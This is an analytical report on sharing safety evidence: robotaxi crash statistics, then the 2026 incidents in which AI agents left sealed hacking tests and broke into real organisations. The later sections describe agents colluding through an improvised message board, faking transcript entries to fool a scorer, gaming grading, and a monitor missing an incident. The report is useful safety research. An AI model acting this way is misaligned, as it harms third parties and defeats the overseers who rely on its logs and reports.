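CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin* (2026) gives a count from the federal data, but nobody can judge from it whether 14 is a lot, because companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many cars they run or how far those cars drive. The agency warns on its page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that it has not adjusted the counts for exposure.

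The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, tried to make the reports from 2021 to 2024 comparable. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers removed duplicates and then judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22% met that standard. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had 89 of these, General Motors' Cruise had 50, Amazon's Zoox had 10 and all other companies had 10.

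Waymo looks the worst on that list, but it is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage. Its cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles without a human driver, or 1.3 per million miles. If all 10 of Zoox's crashes had been driverless, its rate would match Waymo's if its cars had driven about 8 million driverless miles, and be ten times as high if they had driven 800,000.

Mileage alone would not be enough to compare systems, because some streets are more dangerous than others. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where it operates, compared with 0.10 in Phoenix. Two equally good systems could have very different records if one drove only in San Francisco and the other only in Phoenix.

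Companies also fill in the same form differently. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, combined every company's reports and reduced 3,773 filings to 2,450 separate, relevant crashes. When nobody in the car was driving, Waymo entered "None" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. An analyst who searched for driverless crashes between 2021 and 2024 by selecting "None" would find 456, of which 455 were Waymo's.

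Counting tows can also make driverless crashes look more serious than they were. Fleet companies tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. If an analyst treats every crash with a tow as serious, reversing accidents make up about ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. If the analyst counts only tows of the other vehicle, the driverless data contain no serious reversing accidents.

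Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. These are some of the items an analyst most needs to assess what would have happened if the car had acted differently. Tesla had its written accounts redacted until 2026. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the accounts, once public, suggested remote human operators had been driving in at least two robotaxi crashes, which a reader could easily have blamed on the software before then.

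Jang assessed driverless cars without mileage data by using the number of times a fleet was hit from behind as a proxy for its exposure, since cars that drive more should also be hit more often. Human drivers as a group hit others from behind as often as others hit them, a ratio of 1. For driverless cars in the more serious rear-end crashes, the ratio was 0.12, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.23. The method would make driverless cars look safer than they are if they braked so abruptly that people hit them more often, but Jang found no sign of this in the rear-end crashes.

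Without the dominant company's data, the ratio was 0.14, with an interval from 0 to 0.45. A pool can therefore cover every operator but contain little evidence about most of them.

### How many miles are enough?

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. By the statistical rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. This seemed impractical at the time, since 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take over 12 years.

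Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take much longer. It requires data on about (1.96 / 0.2)², or 96, deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

Waymo had driven about 221 million miles without a human driver by March 2026, so one company can now approach the first distance alone. The second distance is about 40 times what Waymo has driven. Pooling several companies' miles would shorten the wait, but it would only give the companies' average rate, not the rate for each one.

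### What the crash rates show

Non-fatal crashes are far more common than fatal ones, so researchers can compare their rates much sooner. The IIHS study is independent of Waymo and uses crashes that people would normally report to the police. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by a team that includes Waymo researchers, divides crashes into 11 types. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison based on insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports. Waymo also publishes a running comparison.

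| Source | Driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | 50 million | Police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Serious injuries | 85% lower |
| Insurance study | 25.3 million | Injury claims | 92% lower |
| Waymo | 221 million | Serious-injury crashes | 94% lower |

Human drivers in the IIHS comparison had about 900,000 crashes in 222 billion miles, so nearly all the random error comes from Waymo's count of 64 crashes. Allowing for chance in that count, the 95% interval for Waymo's crash rate is 60% to 76% below the human rate. Waymo's latest figure implies about 3 serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 50, and the same calculation gives a rate 82% to 99% lower.

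These intervals don't account for errors of judgement, such as in deciding which crashes are reportable. If the IIHS researchers had classed twice as many of Waymo's crashes as reportable, the reduction would have been 37% instead of 68%. Injury figures are also hard to compare because a crash involving an empty car has fewer people to injure. Jang found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car, and that this explained about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injured someone.

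Results from one city may not apply in another. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Collision Repair Mag reported that it was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles. At the average rate for the four cities in the study, human drivers would have about two reportable crashes over that distance, so a single crash could reverse the Austin result. The study also excluded freeways.

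The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers is strong for the places and period studied. It applies to one company and comes from that company's own mileage.

### Rebuilding a crash with a different driver

Crash rates compare whole systems. To assess a particular action, researchers can take a crash that has already happened and simulate it with a different driver:

1. They use records of the crash to reconstruct each vehicle's path and speed up to the impact.
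2. They remove one of the human drivers and put the automated driver in that place. It can replace the person who started the dangerous situation (the initiator) or the one who had to react (the responder).
3. They run the simulation forward, often with the other vehicle following its original path.
4. If the vehicles still collide, they estimate the risk of injury from the new impact.

In a hypothetical example, a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour) when another driver turns across its path 40 metres ahead. A person who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 30 metres before braking. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, over the remaining 10 metres slows the car to about 15 metres per second when it hits. If software drives the car and reacts in 0.5 seconds, the car has 30 metres left and needs 25 to stop with the same braking.

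If the simulated car drove more slowly than the original even before the danger began, it would reach the junction later and might miss the other vehicle by luck. To prevent this, *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for aligning the simulated car with the original crash.

Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) tested driving software in simulations of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. The 72 crashes produced 91 simulations because, when a crash involved two vehicles, the researchers could test the software as both the initiator and the responder. In the 52 simulations where it was the initiator, the software avoided every crash without any urgent manoeuvre. In the 39 where it was the responder, it avoided 32 crashes (82%). In the remaining seven, either the software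 reduced the severity of the crash or another vehicle hit its car from behind.

This is the clearest example so far of using outcomes from one kind of driver to assess another. None of the 72 crashes involved Waymo's software, but each provided a situation in which to test it. The researchers didn't need to know how likely the original drivers were to act as they did, or assume that software and people drive equally well. Unlike replay for language models, the simulation can also produce an outcome.

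### Objections to the reconstructions

If the software had slowed down early, a real driver in the other car might also have braked, or tried to overtake. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), for instance, does not model such reactions, because the other vehicle follows a predetermined path.

Researchers can reduce the guesswork by simulating less of each event. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes simulations of what would have happened if a test driver had not taken over from the software. The simulations use everyone's real behaviour up to the takeover and predict only the next few seconds.

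Another approach is to model human reactions. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents a simulator that divides a crash into stages, including when people notice the risk and when they take emergency action. The simulator reproduced the timing and braking in real crashes better than competing methods. The simulated drivers are therefore more realistic as a group, but nobody can check how a particular driver would have responded to a car that wasn't there.

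The choice of crashes is a harder problem. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, notes that Waymo excluded crashes outside the conditions in which its cars operate. More importantly, the study included only crashes that human drivers had failed to avoid, so it could not test situations that people handle safely but software does not. If software prevented all 72 crashes and caused 80 new ones, it would still get a nearly perfect score in this study. Crash rates from real roads are the better check because they reflect both the crashes that software prevents and the ones it causes.

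All six researchers also worked for Waymo. The IIHS results are independent and point in the same direction, but they mostly cover less severe crashes, so they don't confirm the 82% figure.

Later work has answered a different criticism, that avoiding crashes caused by drunk or distracted people is a low standard. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared Waymo's software with a model of an unimpaired, attentive human driver. In 16 dangerous situations from the Chandler crashes, the software removed 93% of the serious-injury risk and the model driver removed 84%, so the software left less than half as much risk. The test was small and was again Waymo's own.

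### Has one company learned from another's crashes?

A developer could use a competitor's crashes the way Waymo used human drivers' crashes. It would need a detailed description of the situation, but not the competitor's software. Engineers call such a description a scenario, and shared libraries of scenarios already exist. For example, organisations can contribute scenarios to Safety Pool, a database set up by the University of Warwick and the company Deepen AI.

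Researchers are also trying to build scenarios from written reports. *CrashAgent* (2025) describes a system that reconstructs a crash from the text and diagram in an NHTSA report, then changes one vehicle's behaviour so that the crash doesn't happen. This could make old reports more useful, but the published examples don't show whether it made any company's risk estimates more accurate.

A library also needs exposure data. Suppose a car fails two scenarios, one that arises every million miles and another every 100 million. They count equally in a test score, but the first would cause 100 times as many crashes.

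There seems to be no published evidence that one driverless-car company's crash data improved another company's assessment of its own system. Companies may have used each other's data this way privately, since anyone can download the federal crash reports. But those reports give only the month of the crash, form entries and a written account, which is much less detail than the paths and speeds a good reconstruction requires.

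The regulator has learned from the pooled data, though. In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) describes cases in which cars blocked ambulances or failed to recognise flares and smoke. After the letter, even developers that had not yet had such an incident could test their cars for the problem. Nobody has measured whether the letter changed anything.

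A new industry consortium may produce better evidence. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* reports that NHTSA is helping to fund a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for national performance standards. But a month earlier, NHTSA had withdrawn its proposal for a voluntary programme on safety and transparency, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

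### What Cruise left out

Companies write their own accounts of crashes, and these can omit important facts recorded elsewhere on the same form. Jang found that in 112 crashes where the form recorded an airbag deployment, at least 20 of the written accounts didn't mention it. In 26 other cases, the damage data indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. A language model given only the companies' accounts classified 7 of those 26 cases the same way.

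The most serious known omission concerns a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's initial reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. In 2024, the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete reports. It also agreed to pay a $500,000 fine to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report.

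An analyst might want to assess two of the car's decisions. The first was how to respond when the pedestrian landed in front of it, though braking sooner might have helped only a little. The second was whether to move again after stopping, and staying still would have prevented the dragging. Cruise's reports covered only the first decision, so a competitor that reconstructed the crash from them would have tested its emergency braking but had no reason to check whether its own car would pull over with someone underneath.

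More reports of the same kind would not have revealed the gap. The crash rate would have been the same without the dragging, because the event would still have counted as one injury crash. Investigators could reconstruct what happened because the car had recorded video.

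## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 teach other developers?

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers discovered that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking ability. At least one developer searched its old records because a competitor had just published a report of an incident. These events are therefore a natural experiment, though without a control group, on whether one developer's incident changes what another knows about its own systems.

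News of an incident could show other developers what to search for in their logs, reveal a cause that several companies share, or help them estimate how often such incidents happen. The events of 2026 are good evidence that news helps with searching and some evidence that it reveals shared causes, but they provide almost no basis for estimating a rate.

### How the incidents came to light

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes an intrusion into part of its infrastructure by a system of autonomous agents. The company used another AI model to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. But the log covered only what the agents did to Hugging Face, and the company didn't know which model had powered them.

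Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, in an environment with no direct internet access. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with packages, reached the internet and then broke into Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the connection after an internal investigation, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI had records of the task and the models' reasoning, while Hugging Face had records of the damage.

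*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic began searching its own test records on 23 July in response to OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed 141,006 runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed off. By the next day, it had found six runs in which Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed the break-ins.

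OpenAI and Meta disclosed more incidents in August. OpenAI's occurred during testing by an outside company. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reports Meta's statement that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service, much as other developers' models had done.

### A reason to look, and something to look for

OpenAI's announcement gave Anthropic a reason to search its own logs and a description of what to search for. The logs already contained the incidents, and the announcement added no outcomes to them.

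A good description is especially valuable in hacking tests because almost everything an agent does in them looks suspicious. Claude had been working in environments built by Irregular, a security-testing company. Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that existing monitoring tools flag most of the attacks that agents are supposed to make. The real incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A search of those logs for attacks would therefore produce mostly false alarms, and it is much more selective to look for a public web address in a supposedly sealed test.

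The July search missed a fourth incident, from January, which went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic had relied on AI agents to go through the records, and they overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, one of which contained the incident. Anthropic discovered the gap before an outside review began, while gathering transcripts for the reviewer, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

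Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million (just under 2%). Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

### Would they have looked anyway?

OpenAI would probably have discovered its own incident without Hugging Face's disclosure, since its security team had noticed unusual activity. But according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed or not acted on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the behaviour emerged in May, more than two months before the attack. More records of the same kind would have been little use to OpenAI, because it wasn't acting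 on the ones it had.

Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic would probably have taken longer to find its own incidents, because neither it nor Irregular knew that the tests had internet access. Hugging Face's description of an attack by unidentified agents doesn't seem to have prompted a search, but Anthropic started one two days after OpenAI revealed that the agents had come from a test. This suggests that the origin of the attack was the most useful detail, although with only one case, the timing could be a coincidence.

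Even so, Anthropic might have found out another way within weeks. OpenAI also used Irregular, and OpenAI's separate August incident happened in one of Irregular's environments. If OpenAI had found that incident first, Irregular could have warned its other clients. OpenAI's July announcement may therefore have only sped up Anthropic's discovery by some weeks.

Meta probably benefited indirectly. Irregular reviewed its logs after working on the problem with one customer, and later told Reuters that Meta's incident had the same cause as Anthropic's. The news may have passed from OpenAI to Anthropic, then to Irregular and then to Meta, but this is an inference from the dates.

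The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* says that on 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. This kind of alarm works without news from anyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring its tests in real time, or carefully checking their internet connections beforehand, would have helped to reveal its problem sooner. Anthropic could therefore have gained much of what it learned from a competitor's disclosure by making better use of its own records.

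Something similar may have happened again in the autumn. According to The Insider, a Russian news outlet, OpenAI reported that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with US government websites, including the Census Bureau's. In late September, Anthropic discovered cases of its own, some on government websites. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four types, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting around restrictions on data.

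In *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Ghaffary describes an incident in which Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. In another case, agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. Over the summer, it had searched for signs of internet access and incidents as serious as break-ins, which is different from searching for false police tips. The timing is consistent with OpenAI's report having prompted a new search, but doesn't prove that it did.

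### One contractor, several disclosures

Irregular ran the test environments in Anthropic's incidents, Meta's incident and OpenAI's August incident, according to the trade publication ComplexDiscovery. Irregular says all the disclosures after Anthropic's concern the same issue, which came from a single test scenario. In that scenario, a model helps a malicious employee get into a database at an invented company. The company's name turned out to match a real web domain, and the test had internet access. In most runs the model stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful it attacked the real company.

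The five disclosures of July and August represent about three separate causes, so they are not five independent pieces of evidence that hacking tests are dangerous. Three companies reported the consequences of one contractor's mistake, which an analyst should count as closer to one mistake than three. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face began with a newly discovered software flaw, and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, had already cautioned that OpenAI's and Anthropic's first announcements, nine days apart, did not establish an industry pattern.

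In all three of Anthropic's July incidents, an internet connection was open without anyone at Anthropic or Irregular knowing. Still, calling them one mistake is slightly too simple. Anthropic says each incident involved a different fictional scenario, so an unlucky company name can't explain all three.

The shared scenario could be much more informative about the models because several companies' systems faced the same mistake. Differences in how often they left the simulation would mainly reflect differences between the systems. Measuring this would require the number of runs for each model and the number in which it left the simulation. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients. When Irregular published its findings, The Record noted that they didn't include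 the total number of incidents.

Finding a shared cause did help, because a single repair can protect many companies. Irregular disabled the faulty scenario for all its clients. OpenAI reported the flaw that its models had exploited to the software's vendor, which could then fix it for every other customer. In both cases, one company only had to find the problem and tell the right supplier, and developers did not need to exchange logs.

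### Why the counts don't give a rate

Any estimate of how often agents break out of tests and attack someone, if based on the published figures, depends almost entirely on what the analyst divides by.

| Count | Divided by | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 6 runs | 141,006 test runs | 4.3 |
| Anthropic's 7 runs, including January's | 481 million transcripts | 0.0015 |
| Irregular's incidents | Its advanced simulations | Under 10 |

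The two Anthropic rates differ by a factor of about 2,900, mainly because most of the 481 million transcripts came from situations where such an attack was unlikely. The number of hacking tests with an open connection would be a more useful denominator. The closer of the two denominators, 141,006, is only the number of runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access.

The runs are not independent either. Four of Anthropic's six came from the same test and involved attacks on the same company. If those four count as one event, the July search found 3 events, with a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000 runs.

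OpenAI's incident shows the same problem on a larger scale. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had found a way to message each other and had recruited others to help, so the 700 attackers are closer to one event than to 700. If no agent had discovered how to communicate, there might have been no attack. Dividing the number of attackers by the number of agents launched would give a rate of a few per cent at most, but would wrongly treat each attacker as an independent case.

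The counts will also keep changing as companies search. In a newsletter, Parekh (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by late September. Until they have sorted through these episodes, a company may have found more incidents than another only because it searched more thoroughly.

### What outside investigators found in the logs

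Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the Hugging Face attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files that agents exchanged.

In July, OpenAI said its models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. After investigating the attack, METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and they were looking for a general way to get a passing score. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other cooperated through a message board they had improvised in a shared software service.

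A developer that had read only OpenAI's first account might have concentrated on protecting the answers to its own tests. METR's findings also give developers reasons to check whether their tests contain impossible tasks and whether separate agents can communicate through services they share.

METR's understanding depended on which records it received. At first it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. METR substantially revised its report as a result. The wider sample included many of the roughly 500 agents that used the board but didn't join the attack. These agents are similar to the controls in a case-control study.

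The investigation also found that agents had tampered with their own transcripts, a threat to pooling that other industries don't face. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read the transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made it look as though it had run a different command. These were small and obvious experiments, and METR found no sign of larger successful tampering, but it couldn't rule that out. All the statistical methods in the earlier sections rely on the log showing the action the system took.

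METR had limited independence and time. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR said that no redactions affected its conclusions beyond those it noted. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They found mistakes in its work and thought its summaries might be too charitable to the agents.

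Investigators also couldn't run the model most responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says it was an internal research model, which the company had deactivated after the attack. Without it, investigators could read what the agents did but couldn't restart an agent partway through its run to see whether it would make the same choice again.

The investigation's scope did not include how training had produced the behaviour, although METR thinks independent investigators should examine this. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Anthropic's later agreement with METR runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and gives investigators access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

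Some outsiders have investigated incidents without company logs by studying the traces that agents leave on public websites. *Incident Investigations*, by the research organisation Transluce, describes attempts by MiniMax, GLM and Grok models to get around website restrictions during benchmark runs. Transluce could not show that any of these attempts had succeeded. Studying public traces can reveal incidents at companies that have disclosed nothing, but the incidents are often hard to attribute. Neither the model nor its operator was known for another pattern, a series of searches in historical newspapers.

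An organisation affected by an incident can also publish what it saw. Epoch AI, a research organisation, did so in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, which covers three events in October 2026 during a test involving the company Trajectory Labs. Agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, but they accessed no private data. Three months of publicity about tests that affected real organisations did not prevent this one.

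### Using an incident as a test

Anthropic has done the most to test its own models using other companies' incidents. It built simulations based on its own incidents and on those other developers had disclosed, including a simulation inspired by parts of the Hugging Face attack. Like the reconstructions of human drivers' crashes, these tests put a new system in a situation where another has already failed.

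In the simulation based on one of Anthropic's own incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The results therefore don't show how often the newer models would attack a real company.

Anthropic also restarted its models from points in the original transcripts, sometimes after editing the evidence the models saw. In the July incidents, an internal research model had stopped its attack when it recognised that its target was real, and Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might behave better. But the same model kept attacking in most of the restarted runs, so the reassuring behaviour in the original log was only one of the things it might have done.

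The restarts also helped change Anthropic's explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because the models had been told they were in a simulation and seemed to believe it. By September, it had concluded that the models tended to misread evidence in ways that favoured finishing the task. When it gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that its surroundings were real, the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. A developer that relied on the July explanation might have fixed its internet connections without testing whether its models had the same tendency.

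Recorded incidents can also show whether a safeguard would have worked. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the safeguards on OpenAI's released products would have identified the attack as unsafe. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic has published the transcript of the incident, so any developer can check whether its own monitor would make the same mistake. A detailed log can be more useful for this kind of test than a large number of incident summaries.

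### Comparing systems without exchanging logs

Before the summer's incidents, METR had tried comparing several developers' systems directly. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small operation of their own without permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation (*Progress Report*, 2026).

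METR pooled incidents from public documents, cases that companies had reported to it privately, and cheating it had seen in its own tests. It rated each incident by how far the agent had exceeded its instructions and how much it had tried to conceal. A common scale avoids some of the problems that arise when each company uses its own definitions. The companies also didn't have to show each other their logs.

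But a pool can contain only what its contributors have noticed. Anthropic's January incident and at least one of the April break-ins had already happened when METR published its report in May, but Anthropic didn't know about any of them and so could not have reported them. If four companies all overlook the same kind of event, combining their reports will make people more confident that it hasn't happened.

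Developers can also test each other's models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models and published the results. Anthropic has since tested models from across the industry in simulated workplaces. In an updated report on that work, Anthropic describes agents covertly changing code and helping users commit fraud, and stresses that these were not real incidents.

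Running two companies' systems on the same cases gives a direct estimate of how likely each system is to take a given action. The balanced estimator needs these probabilities, and competitors' logs usually don't include them. Like replay, this method adds no data on real outcomes, so it can supplement shared outcome data but not replace it.

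## What do AI developers share now, and under what rules?

By December 2026, AI developers could report incidents to an industry body, several governments and various public databases, and more reporting schemes were planned. Suppose Developer A wants to use these reports to estimate how often its users would lose files if its cleanup agent deleted without asking. It needs to know how many times other companies' agents deleted without asking and how often users lost files as a result. It also needs enough detail to tell whether those users resemble its own.

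None of the schemes collects all of this. Most collect descriptions of things that went wrong, but not how many times the same thing could have gone wrong and didn't.

### What developers share with each other

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with each other. The terms in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* cover three categories:

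- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards)
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons

A cleanup agent deleting the wrong folder might count as a flaw, but it probably doesn't qualify, because the Forum deliberately limits sharing to the most serious risks distinctive to frontier AI.

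The agreement also limits how members can use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses: threat detection, safe model development, incident response, model evaluations, safeguards, safety research, internal safety guidance, monitoring, and vulnerability assessments. Estimating a harm rate would probably count as evaluation or research, so the main obstacle for Developer A is what members share.

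After the first year, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and had used them to make their systems safer. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop test datasets and guidance on handling prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't judge how much members shared or how much the sharing helped.

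Jailbreaks suit this kind of exchange because a member can test one on its own model without knowing how many other prompts failed. It has no such test for a report that another company's agent deleted a folder, because the harm depends on whether that company's customer needed the folder.

The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect information closer to what Developer A needs. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other companies wrote the draft. They belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations. The draft came out on 4 August 2026 with the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

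According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report when an AI system accesses someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it shouldn't. They would also report certain near misses. For each incident, they would preserve the prompts, the record of the agent's steps, and its tool calls, permissions and credentials.

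Under the draft, members would warn affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. They would publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where appropriate, and provide an update on repairs within 90 days.

The later update could matter as much as the first report. Between July and September, Anthropic changed its explanation of its agents' break-ins, so a preliminary account written within 30 days would probably have contained only the first explanation.

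SAFE's designers modelled it on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which doesn't record exposure, so SAFE would lack that data too. An Nvidia executive also used an aviation comparison, likening the software around an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder.

The draft was still open for comment in August, and there seems to be no public evidence that SAFE has begun collecting reports. The drafters named by the Linux Foundation don't include Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

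### A government definition of an incident

In October 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. The definition applies whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

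This definition concerns disobedience more than harm. In each of the following cases, a user could lose the same files:

| What happened | Control incident? |
|---|---|
| A user authorises the deletion of machines 1, 2 and 3, and the agent deletes 5, 6 and 7 | Probably |
| A user asks the agent to clean up a project, and it deletes a folder in the project that the user wanted | Probably not, because deleting folders was part of the task |
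| An attacker hides an instruction on a web page, and the agent follows it and deletes a folder | No, because the attacker instructed the agent |

A count of control incidents would therefore leave out many of the losses Developer A wants to estimate. The definition also differs from SAFE's. If an attacker tricked an agent into breaking into another company, SAFE members would probably have to report the break-in, but it would not count as a control incident.

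The agencies' advice on evidence is more useful. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that they want companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its test environments. With these, an investigator could rerun the model in the same situations and estimate how often it takes a given action. METR couldn't do this for the model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

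The agencies also want companies to keep rejected actions and tool calls, which can include actions that an agent attempted but a safeguard blocked. Suppose Developer A's safeguards blocked 300 attempts to delete a folder without asking, 240 of them for build output and 60 for other folders. Developer B's agent makes such deletions freely, and its users lose wanted files in 0.4% of deletions of build output and 3.6% of other deletions. If the same rates apply to A's customers, the blocked deletions would have caused about three losses:

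240 × 0.004 + 60 × 0.036 = 3.1

This estimate needs both A's log of attempts and B's log of outcomes, so neither company could make it alone. However, the agencies recommend keeping records of rejected actions only as far as an incident investigation requires, and they don't ask companies to exchange them.

After making any reports the law requires, companies can voluntarily send details of incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA. The agencies ask them to focus on what the agent did without permission and why. They also recommend that companies share lessons with evaluators and infrastructure providers, which could help when one contractor's mistake affects several developers, as happened in the summer of 2026.

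The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents, although they may also apply to companies that deploy them. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects that this leaves out the victims. Between July and October, four developers disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions during training or testing, and he estimates that about half reached an outside party. He has counted more than 80 documented cases himself. He has a commercial interest because he sells security services, but the two counts show that even the number of known incidents varies by source.

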